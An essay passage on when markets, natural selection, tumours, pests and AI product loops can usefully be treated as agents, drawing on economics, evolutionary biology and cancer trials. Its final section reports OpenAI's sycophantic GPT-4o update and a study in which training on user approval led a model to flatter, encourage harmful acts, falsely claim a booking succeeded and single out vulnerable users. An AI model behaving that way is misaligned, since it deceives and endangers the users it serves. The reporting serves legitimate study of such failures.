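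A 1994 law change extended San Francisco's rent control to small apartment buildings built before 1980 but left newer ones exempt. In *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality*, Diamond, McQuade and Qian (2019) compared similar tenants and landlords who happened to fall on different sides of this cutoff. Rent control made tenants 20 per cent less likely to move, and fewer of them left the city. But the landlords it covered rented out 15 per cent less housing, because they sold homes to people who wanted to live in them and redeveloped buildings. In the working-paper version, Diamond and colleagues estimate that this reduction raised rents across the city by 5.1 per cent.

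Holding down some rents raised others, as if the market were pushing back, but landlords' individual decisions to sell explain this just as well. Suppose a flat could earn $24,000 a year after costs, which makes it worth $480,000 to a landlord who wants a 5 per cent return. If rent control reduces the income to $18,000, the flat is worth only $360,000. A family that wants to live in it would pay $450,000, so the landlord sells under rent control but would otherwise keep renting it out. Tenants then bid against one another for the fewer rented homes that remain.

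This description also predicts that owners of exempt buildings would behave differently, because their rents weren't capped and rising rents gave them a reason to keep letting. Diamond and colleagues' comparison works because landlords of controlled and exempt buildings faced different incentives. "The market resists rent control" doesn't predict the difference in behavior, because it describes the whole market as one agent and doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

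It also gives the city less help in choosing what to do. In the invented example, a fee of more than $90,000 for taking a flat off the rental market would stop the sale. The landlord might then spend less on repairs, and the city could estimate the reduction from how much money neglect would save. The Cato Institute's *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality*, a brief on the same research, puts the cost to tenants of the higher rents at $2.9 billion in present value. Future residents bear 42 per cent of it, while people already living in the city seem to gain overall. The researchers suggest that the government could insure tenants against large rent increases instead of making landlords do it. That would remove the landlords' reason to sell.

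Thinking of a market as if it pushes back could still help a regulator identify other forms a price might take, such as queues, skipped repairs and side payments, before knowing how particular landlords or drivers will respond. But there is little reason to expect any of these responses unless the regulator can find someone who would gain from it.

### How agent metaphors affect forecasts

Describing share prices as agents can make people's forecasts worse. *Metaphors and the market* (Morris, Sheldon and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes agent metaphors, such as "the Nasdaq climbed higher", from object metaphors, such as "the Nasdaq dropped off a cliff". People can expect a climbing animal to keep going because it is heading somewhere, but they have no such reason to expect a pushed object to keep moving. In an experiment, college students looked at charts of share prices with commentary that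 used agent metaphors, object metaphors or plain descriptions. Those who read agent metaphors were more likely than the others to expect the day's trend to continue.

That expectation has little basis, because daily movements in the stock market are close to random. Suppose someone reads that the market "fought its way upward" and gives a further rise tomorrow a probability of 0.6, when the true figure is 0.5. Their expected log score is 0.5 ln 0.6 + 0.5 ln 0.4, or −0.714, compared with −0.693 for a coin toss. The difference is only 0.02 nats a day, but over 250 trading days of such forecasts it adds up to about 5 nats. Someone who traded on these forecasts would also pay trading costs. Columbia Business School's *When Talking Stocks, Mind Your Metaphors* warns investors that listening closely to market commentary can damage their portfolios. That is plausible, but the experiment measured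 people's expectations, not their earnings.

Morris and colleagues studied end-of-day reports on the American business channel CNBC and found that commentators used more agent metaphors on days when prices rose than on days when they fell, especially if the rise had been steady. This held whether the market was generally rising or falling, and again in the laboratory when the researchers asked people to play a commentator. Their explanation is that things in nature that move steadily upwards are usually alive, while a rock can roll downhill. If so, the line on the chart prompts the metaphor, and the commentator may have no view about what is driving the price. The audience is more likely to hear that a rise will last than that a fall will, even though neither is true.

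Thinking about intentions seems to help people predict prices in at least one setting. Bossaerts, Suzuki and O'Doherty (2016), in *Perception of Intentionality in Investor Attitudes Towards Financial Risks*, review an experiment that used recordings of a small market. Twenty traders had dealt in an asset that paid between 0 and 50 cents, and in some sessions a few insiders knew the payment in advance. Participants watched the orders arrive and guessed every five seconds whether the price would be higher, lower or the same five seconds later. They also watched a film of moving triangles and a circle, which most people see as a scene of bullying, and predicted how far apart the triangles would be. People who were better at predicting the triangles' distance were also better at predicting prices, with a correlation of 0.35, while scores on a test of mathematics and logic were not correlated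 with price prediction.

A correlation of 0.35 accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation between people, which is a modest effect. It also isn't clear that the successful forecasters were treating the market as an agent, because some traders had inside information and were trying to profit from it, and asking what somebody might know is a sensible way to interpret a sudden run of buying. Bossaerts and colleagues insist that markets have no intentions. They add that in a separate study, people who were good at reading intentions again forecast prices better but didn't make better trades.

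In another experiment, the asset lost value each time it paid a dividend, and the researchers told participants that nobody had inside information. Prices in some sessions still rose far above what the remaining dividends could be worth. In those sessions, a brain region used to work out what others intend became more active as orders arrived in irregular bursts. The link was stronger in people more inclined to hold the asset during the bubble. The same region also helps people track other kinds of hidden causes, so its activity doesn't prove that participants were looking for intentions behind the orders, and there was no inside information for them to find.

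## Natural selection as a designer or an opponent

Biologists treat natural selection as a designer when they say it gave the cactus spines to keep animals from eating it, and doctors treat it as an opponent when they say evolution has outwitted an antibiotic. Selection consists only of some heritable variants leaving more descendants than others, and it involves no more planning than the competition that removes unprofitable firms.

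In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes two ways of thinking about evolution in terms of agents. "Type 1" thinking treats the evolved organism as the agent, so a cactus has the goal of surviving and grows spines to achieve it. "Type 2" thinking treats natural selection itself as an agent that chooses, designs or wants. According to Wilson's review of the book, Okasha regards type 1 thinking as well grounded but finds that type 2 thinking often overreaches.

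Type 1 thinking rests on facts about organisms. Many of them pursue a result flexibly, as a plant does when its pot is tipped over and its stem bends upwards again. They also have adaptations, traits that spread because they helped earlier organisms survive and reproduce. According to a summary of Okasha's later paper, *Concepts of agency in biology*, biologists don't usually extend this "as-if" agency to the evolutionary process.

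The two ways of thinking can lead to different predictions. When male lions take over a pride, they often kill the cubs. A designer working for the good of lions would not make males do this, because it leaves fewer lions. A male whose goal is to have as many offspring as possible would do it, because the mothers become fertile again sooner.

### One purpose or several

Okasha adds a condition, unity of purpose, to type 1 thinking. An organism counts as agent-like only if its traits evolved because they all contributed to one overall goal, its fitness, which is roughly the number of offspring it leaves. If its traits serve different ends, he thinks treating the organism as an agent will hinder our understanding of it.

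Wilson objects that a strict reading of this requirement would exclude nearly every organism, since most carry a few genes that spread at the expense of the rest. People have conflicting desires too, and we still treat them as agents. If unity comes in degrees, something with a little disunity can still be described as an agent.

The biologist Andy Gardner (2019) gives a different reply in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*. He argues that Okasha should have asked whether the idea of agency helps biologists make testable predictions, not how well it describes organisms. Biologists who study rabbits accept equations that allow for fractions of a rabbit. To say which form of a trait would be best, a biologist has to name an agent and a goal, but needn't believe that any real organism has reached that form.

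Gardner applies this to groups of genetically identical cells. When a white blood cell engulfs a bacterium, we can treat the cell as an agent, or treat the whole body as the agent and the cell as part of its response to infection. Because the same behavior is best for the cell and the body, both descriptions lead to the same predictions, and Gardner considers them equally valid. This fits the test used for firms and markets. Unity of purpose then matters because, without it, a forecaster can expect a single goal to stop predicting behavior well.

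### Grafen's attempt at a proof

The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to prove when selection produces organisms that act as though they were maximising fitness. His "formal Darwinism" project sets two pieces of mathematics side by side. The first tracks the genes, using an equation published by George Price in 1970. If w is the number of offspring an individual leaves and p records whether it carries a certain variant, the expected change in how common the variant is equals

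Cov(w, p) / mean of w

Suppose half of a population carries the variant and leaves 2.2 offspring each, while the other half leaves 1.8. The covariance between carrying the variant and number of offspring is 0.1, and the mean number of offspring is 2, so the variant's share rises by 0.1/2 = 0.05, from 50 to 55 per cent.

The second piece is a maximisation problem like the one economists use to describe a shopper. An individual has a set of possible traits and "chooses" the one that gives the highest fitness. *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization* (Grafen, 2008) presents an elementary version of the project, in which fitness is the number of successful gametes, the egg and sperm cells that end up in offspring. Grafen then proves links between the two pieces. If every individual has the best available trait, no gene is expected to become more or less common, and no available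 new trait could spread. If some individuals have higher fitness than others, the genes associated with higher fitness are expected to become more common. And if no gene is expected to become more or less common and no available new trait could spread, every individual must already have the best available trait.

These links describe a population in which no further improvement by selection is possible, but they don't show that a population will reach that state. The gene behind sickle-cell disease protects people against malaria if they have one copy and makes them seriously ill if they have two. One copy is best where malaria is common, but if both parents have one copy, on average only half their children will too. The gene's frequency can therefore become stable while many people are still far from the best state.

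Okasha concludes that no theory justifies the general claim that selection maximises fitness, and that biologists have to support it with evidence for each trait. Okasha and Paternotte, in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, nevertheless sympathise with Grafen's aim of making the idea of design precise. Grafen, in *Formalizing Darwinism and inclusive fitness theory*, replies that people who think selection maximises nothing misunderstand what fitness maximisation means. Gardner defends similar theorems by arguing that they identify the agent and its goal without implying that the agent will achieve it. That reading seems the most useful for a forecaster, who can estimate the agent's competence separately.

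A harder problem arises when the best trait depends on what everyone else is doing, which biologists call frequency dependence. Suppose animals meet in pairs over food worth 4 points, measured in extra offspring, and an injury subtracts 8. "Doves" share the food. A "hawk" takes all of it from a dove, but two hawks fight, and each is equally likely to win 4 or lose 8.

| | Against a dove | Against a hawk |
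|---|---|---|
| Dove gets | 2 | 0 |
| Hawk gets | 4 | −2 |

In a population of doves, the average payoff is 2. A single hawk would get 4, so hawks spread until they make up half the population, where both types average 1. Selection has favoured the fitter type at every step and halved the average payoff, just as Braess's drivers each took the faster route and made everyone's journey longer.

An analyst who thought selection was improving the population would get the direction of change wrong. Describing the individual animal as an agent still partly works, because at equilibrium no animal could do better by switching. But since both choices are then equally good, the goal predicts only the mix of choices in the population, not what a particular animal will do.

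### A gene that gains when the plant loses

Unity of purpose fails most clearly when a gene spreads by harming the organism that carries it. Biologists call such genes selfish genetic elements. One of Okasha's examples is male sterility in flowering plants, which can come from genes in the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. In most plants, these genes pass to the next generation through seeds but not through pollen.

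Take a plant that bears 100 seeds and whose pollen fathers another 100 on its neighbours. Each gene in the cell nucleus gets into about half of all 200 seeds, while the mitochondrial genes get into only the 100 that the plant bears itself. Now suppose that a mutation in the mitochondria stops the plant from making pollen, and that the plant puts the saved resources into 10 more seeds:

| | Copies of a nuclear gene passed on | Copies of a mitochondrial gene passed on |
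|---|---|---|
| Normal plant | 100 | 100 |
| Plant without pollen | 55 | 110 |

The mutation gains 10 per cent a generation, although the plant has lost nearly half of its genetic contribution through the nucleus. At that rate, 25 generations could take it from one plant in 1,000 to about one in 100. Anyone who treated the whole plant as an agent trying to leave offspring would have expected the mutation to disappear.

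Treating the genes as the agents works better than treating the plant as the agent, because it predicts something new. A nuclear gene that restored the pollen would become more common, so we should expect such genes to evolve. Plant breeders have found them in maize, rice and sunflowers, among other crops. Wilson points out that we could keep the plant as our agent by saying that it tolerates the sterility, but this is another case of adding a desire to explain each surprise.

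The case for explaining behavior at the level of genes isn't always this strong. Some red fire ant workers behead queens that have a different genotype at a locus named Gp-9. Biologists often describe this as one variant of a gene getting rid of its competitor. Wilson replies that whole ants do the killing, so we may be able to treat the ant as the agent here too. The choice should depend on whether the two descriptions ever predict different killings.

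A forecaster who does choose genes also has to say what a gene is. The biologist David Haig argued that the genes an animal gets from its father have different interests from those it gets from its mother. If a female has young by several males, a father's genes gain when his offspring take more of her resources, while her genes gain when she has some left for her other young. In mice, the father's copy of one gene makes a growth factor, and the mother's copy of another gene makes a protein that removes that growth factor. As Gardner notes, Haig's argument makes sense only if a gene is a particular piece of DNA rather than a variant, because the same variant may come from the father in one animal and the mother in another.

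### How many sons a wasp should have

The best-known predictive success of type 1 thinking concerns insects that mate where they hatch. In 1967 the biologist William Hamilton considered a patch, such as a single fig, in which n mothers lay their eggs. Their sons never leave the patch and compete with one another to mate with the daughters, who then fly off to found new patches.

A mother alone in a patch needs only enough sons to mate with all her daughters, because any extra sons would compete with their brothers for their sisters. When the patch has many mothers, most of a son's competitors come from other families, so an extra son is more valuable.

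To find the best share of sons, suppose that all the mothers lay the same number of eggs. One mother makes a share s of hers sons, and every other mother a share t. For each egg she lays, her success is

W = (1 − s) + [s / (s + (n − 1)t)] × [(1 − s) + (n − 1)(1 − t)]

The first term counts her daughters. The second is her sons' share of the matings multiplied by the number of females available, hers and everyone else's. If all the mothers are doing the best they can, no mother gains by changing s slightly. So we take the slope of W with respect to s, set it to zero, and then put t = s because everyone is in the same position:

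−1 + (1 − s)/s − 1/n − (1 − s)/(ns) = 0

Replacing a daughter with a son costs the mother that daughter (−1) and gains her the son's matings, (1 − s)/s. It also leaves one female fewer for her sons to mate with (−1/n), and the new son takes some matings from his own brothers. Multiplying by ns gives n − 1 = 2ns, or

s = (n − 1) / 2n

The formula needs a small correction for wasps, because their sons hatch from unfertilised eggs and mating between siblings makes a mother more closely related to her daughters than to her sons. Hamilton's corrected formula, from 1979, is (n − 1)(2n − 1) / [n(4n − 1)].

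| Mothers in the patch | Predicted share of sons | With the correction for wasps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | As few as will do | As few as will do |
| 2 | 25% | 21% |
| 10 | 45% | 44% |
| Very many | 50% | 50% |

John Werren tested the theory in the early 1980s on *Nasonia*, a small wasp that lays its eggs on fly pupae. Only about a tenth of a lone mother's offspring were sons, and the share rose towards a half as he put more mothers together, roughly as predicted. The small groups provide most of the evidence. If two mothers produce exactly 25 per cent sons, a forecast of 25 per cent outscores a forecast of 50 per cent by 13 nats over 100 eggs. With ten mothers, a correct forecast of 45 per cent outscores the 50 per cent forecast by only half a nat over the same number of eggs.

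Werren also studied what happens when a second wasp lays eggs in a pupa that another wasp has already used. Suppose the first wasp laid 30 eggs, 3 of them sons. By the same reasoning as before, a second wasp laying 30 eggs should make 6 or 7 of them sons. If she lays only 6, about 4 should be sons, and if she lays only 3, all should be, because the pupa also holds the first wasp's 27 daughters. Werren found that the second wasp's share of sons rose as her brood became smaller relative to the first. This is stronger evidence than the curve for equal broods because here the goal requires something odd.

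The agent description fits fig wasps less well. Edward Allen Herre could count the mothers in Panamanian figs because they die inside, and he found that the share of sons rose with the number of mothers. In 1987 he reported that species came closest to the best share in the situations they met most often. A species whose females usually enter a fig alone adjusts poorly when a fig contains several. How well the wasps adjust therefore depends on what their ancestors experienced, so a forecaster should trust the agent description less in conditions that are new to the species.

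A simple habit can produce much of the same response. Jamie Moore and colleagues found in 2005 that females of one fig wasp species lay most of their sons first. Suppose a mother lays 8 sons and then only daughters. Alone in a fig, she lays 80 eggs, and 10 per cent are sons. In a crowded fig she has room for only 20 eggs, so 40 per cent are sons, even if she can't detect the other mothers. The rule "sons first, then daughters until the space runs out" may therefore predict this species' behaviour as well as the goal does. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter could give a lone mother a fig with room for only 20 eggs. A mother following the habit would still lay 40 per cent sons, while one responding to competitors would lay a much smaller share. Hamilton's theory also explains why the number of sons is 8 rather than 30, which the habit does not.

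### No loss today for a gain tomorrow

Anyone who treats evolution as an opponent needs to know which of an opponent's abilities it has. It responds to incentives, in the sense that changing which traits are advantageous changes which variants spread, but it doesn't look ahead.

A bacterium might grow 20 per cent faster with two mutations but 10 per cent slower with either one alone. A planner would accept the first loss to get the later gain. Selection acts against each mutation as soon as it appears, and after 50 generations the descendants of a bacterium with only one of them will have shrunk to about half a per cent of their original share.

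The double mutant can still arise. If a billion bacteria each have a one-in-ten-million chance of either mutation per generation, about 2,000 single mutants will be alive at any time, because new ones replace those that die out. One of them will acquire the other mutation about once every 5,000 generations, or every seven months if the bacteria divide hourly. So a forecaster should expect such a step to be slow but always give it a probability above 0.

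Doctors use this when they treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once. A bacterium that resists only one of the drugs gains very little. If the doctors gave the drugs one after another, each step towards full resistance would bring an immediate advantage.

Organisms can look ahead even though selection can't. A squirrel that buries nuts in autumn gives up food now to have some in winter. Squirrels do this because winter came every year for their ancestors, and those that buried nuts left more offspring. A type 1 description can therefore include planning, as long as the situation has recurred often enough for selection to shape a response. Type 2 thinking goes wrong when people attribute the squirrel's foresight to selection itself.

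### Treating a tumour as an opponent

Doctors usually give a cancer drug at the highest dose a patient can tolerate until it stops working. If a few of the tumour's cells already resist the drug, this kills their competitors and leaves them the space and nutrients. Adaptive therapy tries to prevent this by stopping the drug while many sensitive cells are still alive. Resistance often puts a cell at a disadvantage when the drug is absent, so the sensitive cells should then outgrow the resistant ones and limit their numbers. In 2019 Kateřina Staňková and colleagues described such treatment as a game in which only the doctor can plan, since cancer cells adapt to present conditions and can't anticipate what the doctor will do next.

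Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2017), in *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer*, tested this idea in a trial of men whose prostate cancer had spread and no longer responded to the usual suppression of testosterone. The men took abiraterone, a drug that blocks an enzyme some tumour cells use to make their own testosterone. Doctors can track tumour size by measuring PSA, a protein that prostate cells release into the blood. Each man stopped taking abiraterone when his PSA had fallen by more than half and started again when it was back to its original level.

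A simplified version of the model shows why the timing matters. Let S be the number of sensitive cells and R the number of resistant ones, on a scale where the tumour has room for 10,000. The resistant cells grow at a rate proportional to

1 − (R + αS) / 10,000

where α is how strongly each sensitive cell holds them back. Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, estimated α at about 6. While R is small, the resistant cells then shrink whenever S is above about 1,700 and grow whenever it is below. In the model, continuous treatment pushes S below 1,000. Stopping early keeps it above the threshold. The estimate used before the trial was 2, which puts the threshold at 5,000 and makes long-term control much harder.

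The 2022 report compares 17 men on adaptive therapy with 16 who took abiraterone continuously at the same hospital:

| | Adaptive (17 men) | Continuous (16 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time until the cancer progressed | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
| Still without progression | 4 | 0 |
| Still alive | 7 | 0 |

The men on adaptive therapy took no abiraterone for about 46 per cent of their time in the trial. (The report's discussion gives 54 per cent, apparently by mistake.)

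The difference is large, but the comparison was not randomised. Zhang and colleagues drew the comparison group from hospital records of men who had met the entry requirements and chosen standard treatment. Men who volunteer for a trial with frequent check-ups may be healthier to begin with. Mistry (2021), in *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial*, had criticised the first report, on 11 men, for not reporting blood measurements known to predict how patients on abiraterone will do. He also rejected its comparison with an earlier trial of 546 men, because those men hadn't needed to respond to the drug before joining. He advised patients to stay on continuous treatment until there was a proper randomised trial.

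In *Response to Mistry*, Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2021) called these questions legitimate and acknowledged that their control groups were imperfect. They showed that the two groups were similar in tumour grade, initial PSA and where the cancer had spread. But they couldn't compare the groups on one of the blood markers, lactate dehydrogenase, because the hospital hadn't routinely measured it in the men on continuous treatment.

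The two groups also differed in what counted as progression. In the adaptive group, a man whose scan showed growth while he was off the drug restarted it and could stay in the trial, and only growth during treatment counted. For a man on continuous treatment, any growth counted. This may be a fair way to measure resistance, but it favours the adaptive group. Survival doesn't have this problem, and the adaptive group's estimated risk of death was 0.41 times that of the other group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.83). An interval that wide normally goes with a p-value of about 0.01, not the reported value of less than 0.001.

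Most of the men on adaptive therapy still progressed, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to overtreatment. Appointments and scans came months apart, so some men stayed on abiraterone after their PSA had dropped below a tenth of its starting level. In simulations, stopping the drug promptly gave lasting control of the cancer. That explanation may be right, but the researchers fitted the model to these same patients, and a failed forecast is easy to explain afterwards. They give a similar explanation for why an earlier randomised trial of on-and-off hormone therapy didn't show that breaks were better. Its patients were treated for eight months before the first break, which according to the model left too few sensitive cells.

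According to *Adaptive therapy and its challenges* (Wu, Strobl and Scott, 2026), adaptive therapy also requires that resistant cells are there from the start, that they compete with sensitive cells, and that the drug doesn't push sensitive cells into a lasting tolerant state. *Adaptive Therapy Exploits Fitness Deficits in Chemotherapy-Resistant Ovarian Cancer* (2025) found that, in mice with ovarian cancer, resistant cells declined without the drug and adaptive dosing prolonged survival.

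But in August 2026, Pressley, Cunningham and colleagues reported the opposite result for mice with lung cancer in *Density dependence and evolvability limit adaptive therapy in non-small cell lung cancer*. The mice lived 52 days on average without treatment, 127 on adaptive therapy and 221 on continuous treatment. The untreated tumours grew almost as though they had unlimited room, so sensitive cells probably did little to hold resistant ones back. Each group had only five mice, though the team includes several researchers who ran the prostate trial and had expected adaptive therapy to work better.

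The randomised trial that Mistry asked for, ANZadapt, has begun. It compares adaptive with continuous treatment in men with the same stage of prostate cancer, using abiraterone or a similar drug. It started in November 2022 with a planned 168 participants, according to Clinical Trials Finder's *ANZadapt*. *ANZadapt*, a page by ANZUP, which runs the trial in Australia and New Zealand, now lists it as in follow-up, and no results have appeared. A randomised trial in ovarian cancer is due to finish recruiting on 30 November 2026, according to Cancer Research UK's *A trial looking at adaptive therapy with carboplatin chemotherapy*. The nearest randomised evidence comes from bowel cancer, where Wu and colleagues report that the IMPROVE trial found treatment breaks can extend survival. But that trial tested breaks in general, not the model used for prostate cancer.

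Calling the tumour an "opponent" is useful mainly because it makes the doctor think about how the tumour will respond. Taken literally, the word hides why the treatment might work. If a tumour had one goal and some foresight, its sensitive cells would stop growing during each break in treatment, so that the resistant ones could multiply unhindered before the drug came back. The sensitive cells can't do this, because each cell type spreads or shrinks according to how well it is doing now, and the doctor relies on this lack of a shared goal.

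### Leaving some pests alive

Farmers have used the same weakness against insects since the 1990s. Bt crops carry a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and make a protein that kills certain caterpillars and beetle larvae. If every field contained the crop, only resistant insects would survive, and they would mate with one another. So regulators in several countries have required farmers to plant a refuge, an area of ordinary plants where susceptible insects can live.

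Suppose that one copy in 1,000 of a gene confers resistance, and that an insect needs two such copies to survive on the Bt crop. Only one insect in a million has two. With no refuge, only these insects survive to breed, and all their offspring are resistant. If a fifth of the insects grow up in a refuge, there are about 250,000 susceptible insects for each resistant survivor, which will almost certainly mate with one of them. Their offspring have only one resistant copy and die on the crop. Resistant copies become only about 0.4 per cent more common per generation.

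This depends heavily on insects needing two copies of the gene to survive on the crop. If a tenth of the insects with one copy also survive, the gene becomes 40 per cent more common each generation, and its frequency passes 10 per cent in under 15 generations. Regulators have therefore wanted crops with a dose high enough to kill insects with one copy, as well as a refuge.

The record broadly supports this reasoning. The pink bollworm remained susceptible to Bt cotton for more than a decade in Arizona, where farmers planted refuges, but became resistant within several years in India, where few farmers did. In a 2013 review of 77 studies from five continents, Bruce Tabashnik and colleagues found that resistance had reduced the effectiveness of Bt crops against 5 of 13 major pests. Pests tended to remain susceptible where refuges were plentiful and insects needed two copies of a resistance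 gene to be resistant. The places compared also differ in other ways, but the theory predicted this pattern before farmers planted the crops widely.

The insects respond to what the farmer plants, but they can't accept a loss this year to be better off in five years. Farmers can, but they may have no reason to, because a farmer who plants a refuge of ordinary crops loses part of the harvest, while the susceptible moths it produces also protect the neighbours' fields. Seed companies have dealt with this in some American maize by mixing ordinary seeds into every bag, so the farmer no longer has to decide whether to plant a refuge. However, larvae that crawl between plants in these mixed fields may eat only a little of the insecticidal protein, which helps insects with one copy of the resistance gene survive.

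## AI products, their users and their makers as one loop

The users and the maker of an AI product respond to each other, much as insects and farmers do. They do so through the product loop, in which users' measured reactions help determine how the product changes. People often describe the result as intended, saying that a chatbot wants to be liked or that its maker wants people hooked.

### Who or what chooses at each step

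OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a detailed public account of such a loop around its chatbot, ChatGPT. The loop starts when a user reads a reply and presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or comes back the next day. The user usually makes this choice with only that reply in mind. OpenAI's staff choose which of these reactions to record and count. Whether a piece of advice turned out well a month later can't affect the product if nobody records it.

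During training, an algorithm scores the model's replies using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe or popular with users. It then adjusts the model to give more replies like those that scored well. Staff choose the signals and how much each counts, but nobody chooses every habit the model picks up.

Staff then test the new version on prepared questions, and experts chat with it informally. In an A/B test, the company gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. People at the company decide whether to launch it.

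The launch also changes who uses the product and how they use it. Users who dislike the new version may leave, so the next ratings come from the people who stayed. Others find new uses for the product. According to OpenAI, by 2025 people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, although this hadn't been a main concern of the company.

The loop therefore has two stages of selection, training and the decision to launch. Training, like natural selection, has no foresight and favours whatever scores well now. The people who decide whether to launch can look ahead, as farmers can when choosing what to breed, if they have a reason to.

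### The update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an updated version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the same week, reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

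By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

The warning signs before the launch had been weak. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, and it did well on most of the prepared questions. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk and its published guidelines discouraged the behavior. The company launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

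User ratings had also entered the loop earlier, during training, because the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If user ratings have weight w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

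candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.8w = 0.6 + 0.2w

Training favours candour as long as w is below 0.4. Suppose w starts at 0.30 and each of two changes adds 0.08. Either change alone raises w to 0.38, so training still favours candour, but both together raise it to 0.46, and training starts to favour flattery.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't publish the weights, or results for a version trained without the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

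### Users who wanted the model back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested. Some said they had lost a companion, and others found the new model cold. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and soon made GPT-5 warmer.

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It reported that only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. That share understates how many people liked GPT-4o, because it was no longer the default and most users couldn't select it without paying. ChatGPT also had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1 per cent could still be several hundred thousand people. Users campaigned again to keep the model, but this time the company went ahead with the removal.

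The protests showed that users can influence a launch directly, by complaining in public or threatening to cancel, as well as through the ratings they give. The protesters' loyalty isn't evidence that they wanted as much flattery as the April update produced, because they were defending GPT-4o without that update.

### Four descriptions of the same events

People have explained the April update in at least four ways. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval, which makes the model the agent. Critics of technology companies more often say the company wants growth. A third explanation treats users, model and company as one system that seeks to keep people coming back. The fourth attributes no goal to anything. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared OpenAI's account to an engineering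 team's outage report, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug".

| Description | What it predicts about the next release | What it recommends changing |
|---|---|---|
| The model seeks approval | It will please each user in whatever way that user rewards, and find a new way if staff block one | The training signal, so that approval no longer pays |
| The company seeks growth | Staff will launch whatever should bring in users and revenue, and withdraw it if a scandal threatens them | The business model, or the fines and lawsuits that affect it |
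| The whole loop seeks retention | Each version will keep users a little better than the last, even after staff remove one of the signals | The launch rule, so that a version can't win by keeping users longer |
| Nobody seeks anything and training climbs a metric | It will score higher on whatever the company counts, even where this drives users away | The metric, after which the problem should stop |

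The rollback counts against the simplest forms of the two descriptions of the loop. The update did well on the company's measurements, but people overruled them. The growth description can explain this, since public ridicule could drive users away from OpenAI. It can also explain why the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers in August and retired it once few people chose it.

But nobody wrote these forecasts down beforehand. If OpenAI had kept the April update, we could have said it wanted growth and the ratings were good. If it had kept GPT-4o in 2026, we could have said it wanted to keep its most devoted customers. Without a rule for weighing these considerations, the growth description will fit any decision.

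The four descriptions can all be partly right because they apply to different parts of the loop and different lengths of time. A finished model doesn't gain anything from a thumbs-up, but the process that trains it may adapt, as with Kenton and colleagues' thermostat. A forecaster might treat the model as a bundle of habits when predicting one conversation and the company as an agent when predicting next year's launches.

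### Training a model on its users' approval

Researchers can reproduce the training part of the loop without a company. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with other language models playing the users. In each round, the model talked to these simulated users and received positive or negative ratings. An algorithm then adjusted the model to produce more of what had earned positive ratings.

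They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training and at first behaved well almost everywhere. They tried four settings in which they expected trouble:

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a therapist-like chatbot | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the user |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about an error | To say that the booking had gone through |
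| Asking whether to try something harmful | Having tried it, because the simulated user then had a good experience | To leave out the risks |
| Asking about politics | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. No company was seeking growth, and the simulated users couldn't leave, so retention wasn't a factor. Optimizing a metric was enough to produce the behavior. Other factors may also have contributed to the GPT-4o update, but a hidden motive isn't needed to explain flattery.

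In another version of the therapy setting, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from what they revealed about themselves and behaved properly with everyone else. The researchers had described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but say the result held without such clues.

Such selective harm is easy to miss. If a model encouraged nine in ten of those users, about 1.8 per cent of all its conversations would be harmful, and someone who read 50 random conversations would have about a 40 per cent chance of seeing no harmful ones. The trained models often scored much the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

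A model that adjusts to each user looks more like an approval-seeker than one that flatters everybody, but training could also have given it a fixed rule, such as "encourage people who sound like this". An experimenter could tell the two apart by having these users reward honesty, without retraining the model. A model with the fixed rule would keep encouraging them even after they objected.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce it, even when these made up three-quarters of the training data, but did improve the model's scores on the standard tests. They then had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination.

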